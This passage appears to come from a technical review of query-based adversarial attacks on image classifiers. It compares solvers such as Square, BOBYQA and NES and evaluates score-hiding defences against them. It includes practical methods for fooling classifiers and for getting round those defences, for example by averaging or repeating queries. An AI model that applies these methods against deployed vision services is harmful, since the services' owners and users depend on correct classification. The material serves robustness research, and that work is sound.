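For CIFAR-10, Ughi and colleagues took ten correctly classified images from each class and aimed each at all nine wrong classes, which makes 900 attacks for every solver and every ε. For ImageNet, they used random images and targets, with 200 attacks on one network and 160 on the other. The limits were 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet. All the networks were ResNet50s, with and without adversarial training. These are some of the success rates for the three strongest solvers:

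| Network | ε | Queries | Square | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.05 | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.005 | 3,000 | 20% | about 13% | about 13% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.05 | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

Square did best on undefended networks. On ImageNet, its success rate was an average of 4.5 percentage points higher than that of Parsimonious across the values of ε. Adversarial training changed the ranking, especially on ImageNet, where Square succeeded about a fifth as often as Parsimonious.

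GenAttack had the lowest success rate in almost every test. Frank–Wolfe was close to the best methods only on CIFAR-10 at very small ε, and on the undefended ImageNet network at ε = 0.05, Square's success rate was 1.66 times Frank–Wolfe's. GenAttack and Frank–Wolfe both look much weaker here than in their own papers, probably largely because of the query limit. In those papers, Frank–Wolfe averaged about 15,000 queries on ImageNet and GenAttack's median was about 11,000, so a limit of 15,000 would cut off many attacks that would otherwise succeed.

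BOBYQA did relatively better as ε shrank. On ImageNet, its success rate fell more slowly than the others' and was 1.42 times Square's at the smallest ε tested. Parsimonious also overtook Square at that end of the range. These results conflict with the same paper's statement that Square was consistently ahead on the undefended ImageNet network, which must hold only for larger values of ε.

Ughi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how many corners of the feasible box are adversarial examples. When ε is large, there are many, so a solver that jumps between corners soon finds one, but at small ε there are few, and it helps to model the loss first. This is plausible, but BOBYQA usually finishes at a corner too, so its advantage probably comes from how it chooses the corner. Its linear model is also more accurate in a small box, where the loss is closer to linear. Neither explanation fits CIFAR-10,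 where Square still succeeded about 50% more often than BOBYQA at ε = 0.005.

### When most of the image is off limits

In another test, Ughi and colleagues ran the three strongest solvers on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and let them change only the 1,000 pixels with the highest local contrast. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so this must mean 1,000 of its 3,072 pixel values. They set this limit to imitate defences that filter out fine detail and attacks that must look like graffiti or stay in one area. None of the solvers could change pixels in blocks.

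BOBYQA had the highest success rate at small ε. Parsimonious and Square were almost equal at large ε, and Parsimonious was ahead at ε = 0.05. On ImageNet, the same restriction left only 0.4% of the pixel values free to change, and no attack succeeded within 15,000 queries.

The test conditions suit BOBYQA. With batches of 25 and about five extra queries per batch, it can cover 1,000 values in about 1,240 queries, so the budget allows two full sweeps. Covering all 3,072 values separately would take about 3,800 queries, which exceeds the budget. Square has to use squares one pixel wide, which removes its main strength.

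The results of Ughi and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that moving pixels in blocks saves queries without changing how the solvers rank. Square led BOBYQA at small ε when both could use blocks and the whole image, and trailed it when they could use neither. The test changed both conditions at once, so it cannot show which reversed the order.

### The earlier test that favoured BOBYQA

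In their February 2020 paper, Ughi and colleagues concluded that attackers should use Square or Parsimonious when ε is large, and BOBYQA when ε is small or the network is defended. At ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10, BOBYQA's success rate was 1.15 times Square's on an undefended network and 1.59 times Square's on a defended one. The query limits were the same as in the December comparison, but much else was different:

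| | February 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | Small convolutional network | ResNet50 |
| ImageNet network | Inception-v3 | ResNet50 |
| CIFAR-10 defence | Defensive distillation | Adversarial training |
| ImageNet defence | Adversarial training, 2016 method | Adversarial training, 2019 version |
| BOBYQA's variables on CIFAR-10 | Separate pixel values | Blocks, then smaller blocks |
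| BOBYQA's first grid on ImageNet | 4 × 4 × 3 | 2 × 2 × 3 |
| BOBYQA's batch size | 50 | 25 |
| Frank–Wolfe included | No | Yes |

The claim about defended networks did not hold in the December experiments, where Parsimonious beat BOBYQA on both adversarially trained networks and Square narrowly beat BOBYQA on one. The original evidence was also weak. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier one, and Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2016 that it adds little robustness. On ImageNet at ε = 0.01, the defence lowered BOBYQA's success rate by 5.1 percentage points and Parsimonious's by 7.8. With 149 attacks on one network and 116 on the other, the difference of 2.7 points comes to three or four attacks. At large ε, some of the defended networks were easier to attack than the undefended ones, which the February paper suggests is because the defences focus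 on small perturbations.

The December results partly support the claim about small ε. On ImageNet, BOBYQA still improved relative to the other solvers as ε shrank, and it did best in the restricted CIFAR-10 test. But it lost its lead in ordinary CIFAR-10 attacks, even though the December version had added blocks. The change of network is a likely reason, since the small convolutional network used in February was much simpler than a ResNet50. Both papers support using a corner search when ε is large.

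### How far to trust the ranking

With 200 attacks and a success rate near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. Square's average lead of 4.5 points over Parsimonious on undefended ImageNet is smaller than that, so a lead of that size at any single ε could be due to chance. The gap between 7% and 33% on the adversarially trained network is far too large to be due to chance, while the gap between BOBYQA's 24% and Parsimonious's 33% is borderline. Every solver attacked the same images, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than these margins suggest.

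The CIFAR-10 sample is larger, but its variety is limited because the 900 attacks use only 100 images. An image close to several other classes can produce several easy attacks. Ughi and colleagues calculated confidence intervals and say that their curves identify the best solver almost surely on CIFAR-10 and with high confidence on ImageNet. That seems right for the large gaps, but confirming a lead of 29% to 25% would require more images.

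The solvers' settings are a bigger concern. Ughi and colleagues ran the other four solvers with their inventors' recommended settings, but tuned BOBYQA themselves and revised it between the two papers. Because this gave BOBYQA an advantage, the wins for Square and Parsimonious are more convincing, but Square's 7% is less so. Adversarially trained networks seem to respond less to fine patterns such as Square's starting stripes, so Square may have used much of its query budget replacing a poor start. A different starting pattern or larger squares might have helped, but the comparison doesn't test this. Andriushchenko and colleagues had used Square to match the best white-box attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST network, though with far more queries per image.

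### Unequal attackers and easy tests

Suya and colleagues found that many papers compare a new attack with older ones that had less information. One example is ODS-RGF, which uses four substitute networks to choose the directions in which it estimates the gradient. It needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which uses no substitutes. Suya and colleagues then gave Square the same four networks in the simplest way. They made adversarial examples on the substitutes, submitted them to the target, and ran Square only on the images whose examples failed to transfer. This hybrid needed 117 queries on average and succeeded every time, while ODS-RGF succeeded 97.7% of the time, so most of ODS-RGF's original advantage had come from having substitutes at all.

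Another problem is copying results from other papers. *STROKE* (2026), which describes an attack that covers a small part of the image, compares its main results with figures published elsewhere and states that these are not fully matched reruns. A separate table compares attacks that its authors reran on the same images and hardware, counting queries the same way. These reruns are much better evidence, because a different copy of a network or a different sample of images can change the number of queries considerably.

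Easy tests hide differences between attacks. In an untargeted test by Suya and colleagues on Inception-v3, Square fooled the network on about 35% of images with its first query, before it had any scores to guide its search, so success on those images doesn't measure how well an attack searches. Suya and colleagues recommend testing with targeted attacks, small query budgets and adversarially trained networks, where the differences are larger. The December comparison by Ughi and colleagues is old but still worth using because it meets all three conditions.

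They also want papers to report running time. In one of their tests, where the attacker saw only labels, a Bayesian optimisation attack beat the simpler RayS attack with few queries but lost when both had equal time. When the attacker saw full scores, Square beat Bayesian optimisation on both queries and time. Time matters most to someone who runs the classifier on their own machine, where queries cost almost nothing. In the comparison by Ughi and colleagues, Square was the fastest solver per 1,000 queries and Parsimonious took about four times as long, although nobody had optimised the programs for speed.

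### Square Attack's place among newer methods

Square remains the standard baseline for score-based attacks that use no other model. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) provides a common code library for 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks and reports 14,950 evaluations run with it, 988 of them for score-based attacks. The evaluations cover targeted and untargeted attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images. Square was the best random search, and SignHunter was the best gradient-estimation method. MCG and PRGF performed best overall, but they also use substitute networks.

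The benchmark improves on the older comparison by testing newer architectures and several samples of images. Results changed little across five sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, so samples of this size appear to be large enough. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, resisted query-based attacks better than the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to smoother boundaries between the classes. The success rates from 2020 may therefore be too high for newer networks, even undefended ones.

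None of the leading attacks that Zheng and colleagues name is model-based, but RIBA, a recent attack by Krone and colleagues, uses a similar idea. It trains a small neural network, the critic, on the perturbations tried so far to predict the log margin. It then uses the critic to adjust a probability distribution over perturbations and draws the next query from that distribution. Like BOBYQA's linear function, the critic lets the attacker search for a better perturbation without using queries. But the critic covers all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, whereas BOBYQA works on a batch at a time.

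In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with ε at eight grey levels, RIBA and Square both fooled the network on every image, but RIBA averaged 107 queries and Square 147. On ImageNet, RIBA searched a 32-by-32 version of the perturbation and scaled it up to the image's size. Its median query count on ViT-B/16 was 22.5% lower than the competition's, but its average was slightly higher. RIBA needs much more local computation than Square. It makes 160 updates to the critic and the distribution for every query, while Square only chooses a random patch. Krone and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, where the critic would have to learn from many more queries.

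### Help from substitutes and generators

MCG and PRGF outperform Square partly because they get extra information from a substitute model, as the hybrid test by Suya and colleagues showed for ODS-RGF. The advantage still matters in practice, since anyone can download an ImageNet network to use as a substitute. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks with substitutes needed fewer queries and worked better with small perturbation budgets. They see 2022 as the turning point, because most earlier score-based methods improved either the success rate or the number of queries, while the new combinations of substitutes and queries improved both.

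Attacks rely on substitutes to different degrees. GreedyPixel, by Wang and colleagues, uses one only to decide which pixels to try first. MCG relies on them much more, training a generator, a network that produces perturbations directly, so that it can start near a good solution.

*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) describes a targeted attack that trains a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise in steps. On ImageNet, the attack reached the target class for 93.71% of images against DenseNet-169, a convolutional network, with an average of 2.12 queries. Against DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, it succeeded on 64.05% with an average of 60.26 queries.

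An attack that averages two queries does little searching, because its generator has already learned what fools networks of this kind. The queries mainly test whether the generated image works. The average also leaves out the generator's training, which took 100 passes through the data. That training is easier to justify for an attacker who wants to change thousands of images than for one who has a single image. The comparison may also understate what the competing attacks can do. MCG's success rate stayed below 13% on the convolutional networks in this test, although it was the strongest targeted score-based attack in BlackboxBench. RayS, another competitor, uses only the network's labels, not its scores.

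Diffusion models can also change which solver works best. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, from November 2026, the diffusion model gradually rebuilds the original picture. At each step, a score-based attack changes the model's compressed version of the picture. The researchers tried six attacks in this role against eleven ImageNet networks, which classified 89.4% of the original images correctly on average. The table shows the average accuracy that remained, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

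| Attack on the compressed picture | After up to 360 queries | After up to 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

ZOsignSGD is closely related to NES and compares each random point with the current one. Both methods estimate gradients, and both beat Square here. The researchers conclude that changing every value of the compressed picture at once helps. Square's patches suit the first layer of an image classifier, but here each patch passes through the diffusion model's decoder before reaching the classifier, so that advantage may disappear.

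Newer networks were not always harder to attack. Under NES with up to 360 queries, ConvNeXt kept an accuracy of 40.5% and the older ResNet-50 kept 22.4%, in line with BlackboxBench. But the two MLP-Mixers, which are also newer than ResNet-50 and use neither convolutions nor attention, kept only 15.0% and 12.7%.

The strongest of the six attacks reduced average accuracy to 9.6% on four adversarially trained networks and 12.1% on the ordinary ones. Ughi and colleagues had found adversarially trained networks much harder to attack, but their solvers could change each pixel only by a limited amount. The diffusion attack limits how much the compressed picture can change but not how much the final pixels can, so it can make changes that adversarial training did not prepare the network for. It is also untargeted, and reaching a random class chosen in advance would probably take many more queries.

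## When scores are hidden, rounded or randomised

All the solvers described so far need an accurate value of the loss after every query. A service can prevent this by leaving scores out of its reply, or by rounding or randomising them. The network still misclassifies the same inputs, but the attacker has more trouble finding them.

### When the target's score is missing

An attacker who sees only the top five probabilities can't compute the log-odds loss unless the target class is one of the five. The target is rarely in the top five at the start, and most small changes to the image won't bring it there.

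Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting with a photograph that the classifier already assigns to the target class and gradually moving it towards the original image. The attack first shrinks the box of permitted images around the original as far as it can without pushing the target off the list. It then uses NES to raise the target's probability within the current box, which makes room to shrink the box again. It repeats both steps until the box has shrunk to the budget ε and the target has the highest score.

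"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" tests the hardest version of the partial-information setting, in which the service returns only the top class and its score, so the image has to stay in the target class throughout. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with 99.2% with full scores, and took a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many. Part of this increase comes from how slowly the attack tightens the limit on each pixel's distance from the original image. The limit starts at 0.5 and shrinks by at most 0.001 per step, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 450 steps, or 22,500 queries at 50 per step.

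The same method made Google's image-labelling service label a picture of skiers "dog", with ε at 0.1. Google did not publish the service's list of classes. This was a single demonstration, but it shows that a targeted attack can work without the log-odds loss.

### When only the label remains

With labels alone, the attacker can tell only whether the classifier puts an image in the target class t. To replace the missing score, Ilyas and colleagues made 50 copies of the image, added slight random noise to each, and used the share that the classifier still labelled t. If 40 of the 50 were, the score was 0.8. Near the edge of the target region, moving inwards raises this share, so NES can estimate a direction from it. Further from the edge, the share stays at zero or one and gives no direction.

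Each NES step uses 50 points, and each point now needs 50 copies, so a step takes 2,500 queries. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. That is close to 50 times the 49,624 queries used by the attack with access to one score, so the copies account for almost all of the increase.

Newer attacks substitute a distance for the loss. Yuan and colleagues move every pixel value up or down by the same amount r, in a fixed pattern of signs, and search for the smallest r at which the label becomes t. The attack succeeds once this distance is at most ε. Their method, GuidedRay, is a direct search over corners. It takes its first pattern from an image of the target class, then reverses blocks of signs and keeps the changes that shorten the distance.

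With random targets and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.03. On ImageNet, at ε = 0.2 (51 grey levels), it succeeded on 40.2%, or 77.4% if the attacker had 30 images of the target class instead of one. Because this ε is larger, the ImageNet results are not comparable with the figure of 2.7 million queries at ε = 0.05. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the success rate was 5.7%.

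### What rounding, noise and rescaling do to the loss

Rounding hinders a targeted attack most at the start, when the target probability is low. If a service returns every score but rounds the probabilities to three decimal places, any target probability below 0.0005 appears as zero. An attacker who raises it from 0.000001 to 0.0004 reduces the log-odds loss from 13.8 to 7.8 without seeing any change. Once the probability reaches 0.01, the smallest visible change shifts the loss by about 0.1, and at 0.1 by about 0.01.

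Random noise makes it harder for the attacker to tell which candidate has the lower loss. If two candidates differ by 0.1 and the service adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each loss, the attacker picks the worse one 24% of the time. Averaging ten replies for each candidate reduces this to about 1% but takes ten times as many queries. Noise can also change the label for honest users. In one test in *Random Logit Scaling*, adding noise to the input lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

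Random rescaling avoids that problem. The service multiplies all the logits by a positive random number, drawn afresh for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, but every gap between logits, including the log margin, is multiplied by that number. Suppose two candidates have log margins of 2.0 and 1.9, and the service happens to rescale them by 0.8 and 1.2:

| Candidate | True log margin | Scale | Log margin the attacker sees |
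|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| B | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.28 |

Candidate B is closer to the target class than candidate A, but A looks better after rescaling. Both margins are still positive, so neither label changes. Rescaling can reverse the order of two candidates only if the ratio between their scales is larger than the ratio between their margins. With scales from 0.8 to 1.2, the scale ratio is at most 1.5, so a candidate with half the margin of another always looks better. With scales from 0.5 to 10, the scale ratio can be as large as 20.

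### Which solvers suffer

Methods that subtract nearby loss values magnify any error. ZOO is the most vulnerable because its steps are tiny, but rescaling causes errors large enough to distort BOBYQA's results too. If an image's log margin of 2.0 is multiplied by 0.8 on one query and 1.2 on another, its loss appears to change by 0.8 even though the image is the same. That would give BOBYQA's linear model a false slope of 24.

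BOBYQA's model passes exactly through every sample, so it also has no spare samples to average out errors. A falsely low value distorts the model, and the solver can mistake that point for the best one and build its next trust region around it. None of the three defences described below has published results against a model-based attack.

Methods that only compare values can tolerate errors smaller than the difference between two candidates, but a large error can stall them for a long time. Suppose each log margin is multiplied by a random scale drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10. If the current image has a true margin of 2.0 and drew a scale of 0.5, its recorded loss is 1.0. A better candidate with a margin of 1.9 will look better only if its scale is below 0.526, which has a probability of about 0.3%. NES takes fresh measurements at each step, so a bad reading affects one step and the attack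 then continues.

### Dashed Line Defense

Three defences from 2026 change the scores after the network has computed them but leave the label unchanged. Their designers could learn from the weakness of AAA, a 2022 defence that makes the reported loss rise in places where the true loss falls. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that reversing an attack's direction whenever it stopped making progress raised its success rate against AAA on a CIFAR-10 network from 45.8% to 81.4%. A defence therefore has to be tested against attackers who know how it works.

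*Dashed Line Defense*, from February, changes the margin between the two highest logits. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6, and each interval into narrow strips. In every other strip, the reported margin falls as the true margin falls. In the strips between, it is much lower and moves the wrong way. The table shows four margins from neighbouring strips, with the confidence they imply if the top two classes hold all the probability:

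| True margin | Reported margin | True confidence | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 3.86 | 95.0% | 97.9% |
| 2.82 | 0.95 | 94.4% | 72.2% |
| 2.70 | 3.69 | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| 2.58 | 1.03 | 93.0% | 73.6% |

An untargeted attacker tries to bring the margin below zero. A search that starts at a true margin of 2.94 will accept 2.82, because the reported margin drops to 0.95. It will then reject 2.70, 2.58 and every other improvement short of success. It may even move back up to a true margin of 4.02, which is reported as 0.59.

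The tests used Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε at 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They included attackers who adapted their search to the defence, and the most effective of these sometimes accepted a candidate that looked worse. The table shows the share of images each network still classified correctly:

| Network | Undefended, ordinary attack | Defended, ordinary attack | Defended, adapted attack | Undefended, adapted attack |
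|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 72.3% | 60.9% | 58.1% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 76.4% | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 91.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The last two columns are nearly equal, so the defence barely affects the adapted attack. The network is protected because that attack is weak even without the defence. A better search that also tolerates false readings might do much more damage, so these figures probably overstate the protection. The paper also proves that an attack is extremely unlikely to succeed against a randomised version of the defence if each step changes the margin only slightly. If no step changes it by more than 0.5, the probability of success is at most 0.05%. The ordinary attack succeeded on 28% of images against WideResNet-50, presumably because Square Attack's early steps change the margin by much more than 0.5.

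Honest users get the correct label just as quickly, but the confidence score becomes unreliable. In the example, two almost identical images get confidence scores of 98% and 72%. All the experiments used untargeted attacks.

### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling*, from July, uses the rescaling described above, with scales drawn evenly from 0.5 to 10 or from 0.5 to 1,000. The main tests covered three CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network, with ε at 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. These are the success rates on one of the CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-18:

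| Attack | Undefended | Scales 0.5 to 10 | Scales 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| ZOsignSGD | 94.6% | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| Square | 100% | 59.9% | 43.1% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 18.8% | 17.9% |
| Bandits | 100% | 25.7% | 1.6% |

NES holds up best, although it divides score differences by a tiny distance, which magnifies errors. Bandits also estimates gradients, but it carries its estimate from one step to the next, and it almost stops working. This suggests that whether errors persist between steps matters more than how large they are.

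Square Attack's remaining successes mostly come early in the search. On ImageNet with the wider range, it still fooled the network on 48.5% of images, but the average successful attack took 14 queries, down from 74 without the defence. Square Attack's starting stripes fool many networks without any search, and no change to the scores can prevent that. The stripes should rarely produce one particular class out of 1,000, so the defence may work better against targeted attacks. The paper analyses a targeted loss but reports no targeted experiment.

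It does test attackers who know about the defence and average several replies for each candidate. With scales from 0.5 to 10, Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-18 rose from 40.5% with one reply to 55.5% with ten. In a separate test with 50 replies, the rate was 72.2%, with an average of 1,184 queries per success. Averaging is only one response to the defence, so these figures are a minimum for what an informed attacker could achieve.

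The wider range removes nearly all the information from the scores. About 95% of the scales are above 50, so even a gap of 0.1 between the top two logits grows to more than 5, which produces near certainty. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error, which measures how far confidence differs from accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.5%. The network misclassifies 4.5% of those images, so we would expect the same calibration error if its confidence were always 100%. With scales up to 10, the calibration error averaged 4.0%.

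### Gradient confusion

In the defence Javeri and colleagues published in October, the service uses its access to the network to calculate how each score responds to changes in the pixels. It then looks for slightly different probabilities whose slopes would lead an attacker in the wrong direction. The same image always gets the same reply, so averaging repeated replies doesn't help the attacker.

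The tests used untargeted attacks with 1,000 queries and ε at 0.05. On a CIFAR-10 network, the defence lowered Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, while random logit scaling lowered it to 47.3%. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the defence lowered it from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA lowered it further, to 26.7%.

The slopes probably explain only part of this, and abrupt jumps in the returned scores may explain much of it. The slopes were meant to turn the false direction more than 90 degrees from the true one, but over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was only about 25 to 28 degrees. Following a direction that far off would still reduce the true loss about 90% as fast as the true direction would. For small random steps, an error of that size would reverse only about 15% of comparisons.

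Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer. The one that averages replies succeeded on 24.0% of images and the one that reverses direction on 30.1%, both lower than the ordinary Square Attack's success rate. These attacks were designed for other defences, so nobody has yet shown how gradient confusion performs against an attack built for it.

The method distorts the scores more than random logit scaling does. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to an image's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for scaling. This exceeds the method's limit of 0.5, perhaps because it adjusts the probabilities again after optimising them. Replies also take about 15% longer to compute.

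### Whether hiding the loss is a defence

The main objection to all three defences is that they don't remove the adversarial examples. A label-only attack gets the same replies with or without the defence, and an image made on a substitute network transfers just as well. An attacker therefore never needs more effort than the easiest attack that ignores scores requires. In 2018, a targeted attack of this kind could take millions of queries, but GuidedRay now often needs only a few thousand on CIFAR-10.

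In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) criticised randomised defences in which the label can vary between queries. If such a classifier gets an image right 99% of the time, an attacker who submits it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one error. When they fixed the random choices in three defences and attacked them with full access to the network, two were about as robust as before. The third, which cleans images with a diffusion model, fell from 88% to 67% accuracy under attack with one fixed noise pattern, but recovered fully when it alternated between three such patterns.

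Random logit scaling never changes the label, so resubmitting an image cannot produce a lucky error. Lucas and colleagues also accept that randomness can help against black-box attacks that rely on queries. But *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that even when a defence has a huge number of possible random choices, an attacker can often succeed by considering only a moderate number of them. The designers of the dashed-line defence rejected, for a similar reason, a version in which the service picks at random between a high and a low reading of the margin for each reply. An attacker could repeat a query until both readings had appeared and keep the higher one, which always falls when the true margin falls. The designers estimate that seeing both takes five queries on average, but with even odds it takes three.

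*Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges that an attacker can remove the effect of the randomness by repeating queries enough times, but argues that needing the extra queries is itself a protection. On ResNet-18, an attacker who averages 50 replies needs about ten times as many queries per success as on the undefended network, and still fails on more than a quarter of images. The extra queries cost only about $1.60 per image at Google's listed price. The risk of detection is a better argument for the defence, because few honest customers send the same picture 50 times.

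That reply is reasonable for a service that must return scores but limits queries and watches for suspicious ones. A service whose customers need only the label can withhold the scores, which hides more from the attacker without misleading anyone. Hiding the loss doesn't help with measuring robustness, and the owner can switch off any of these three defences to test the network underneath.
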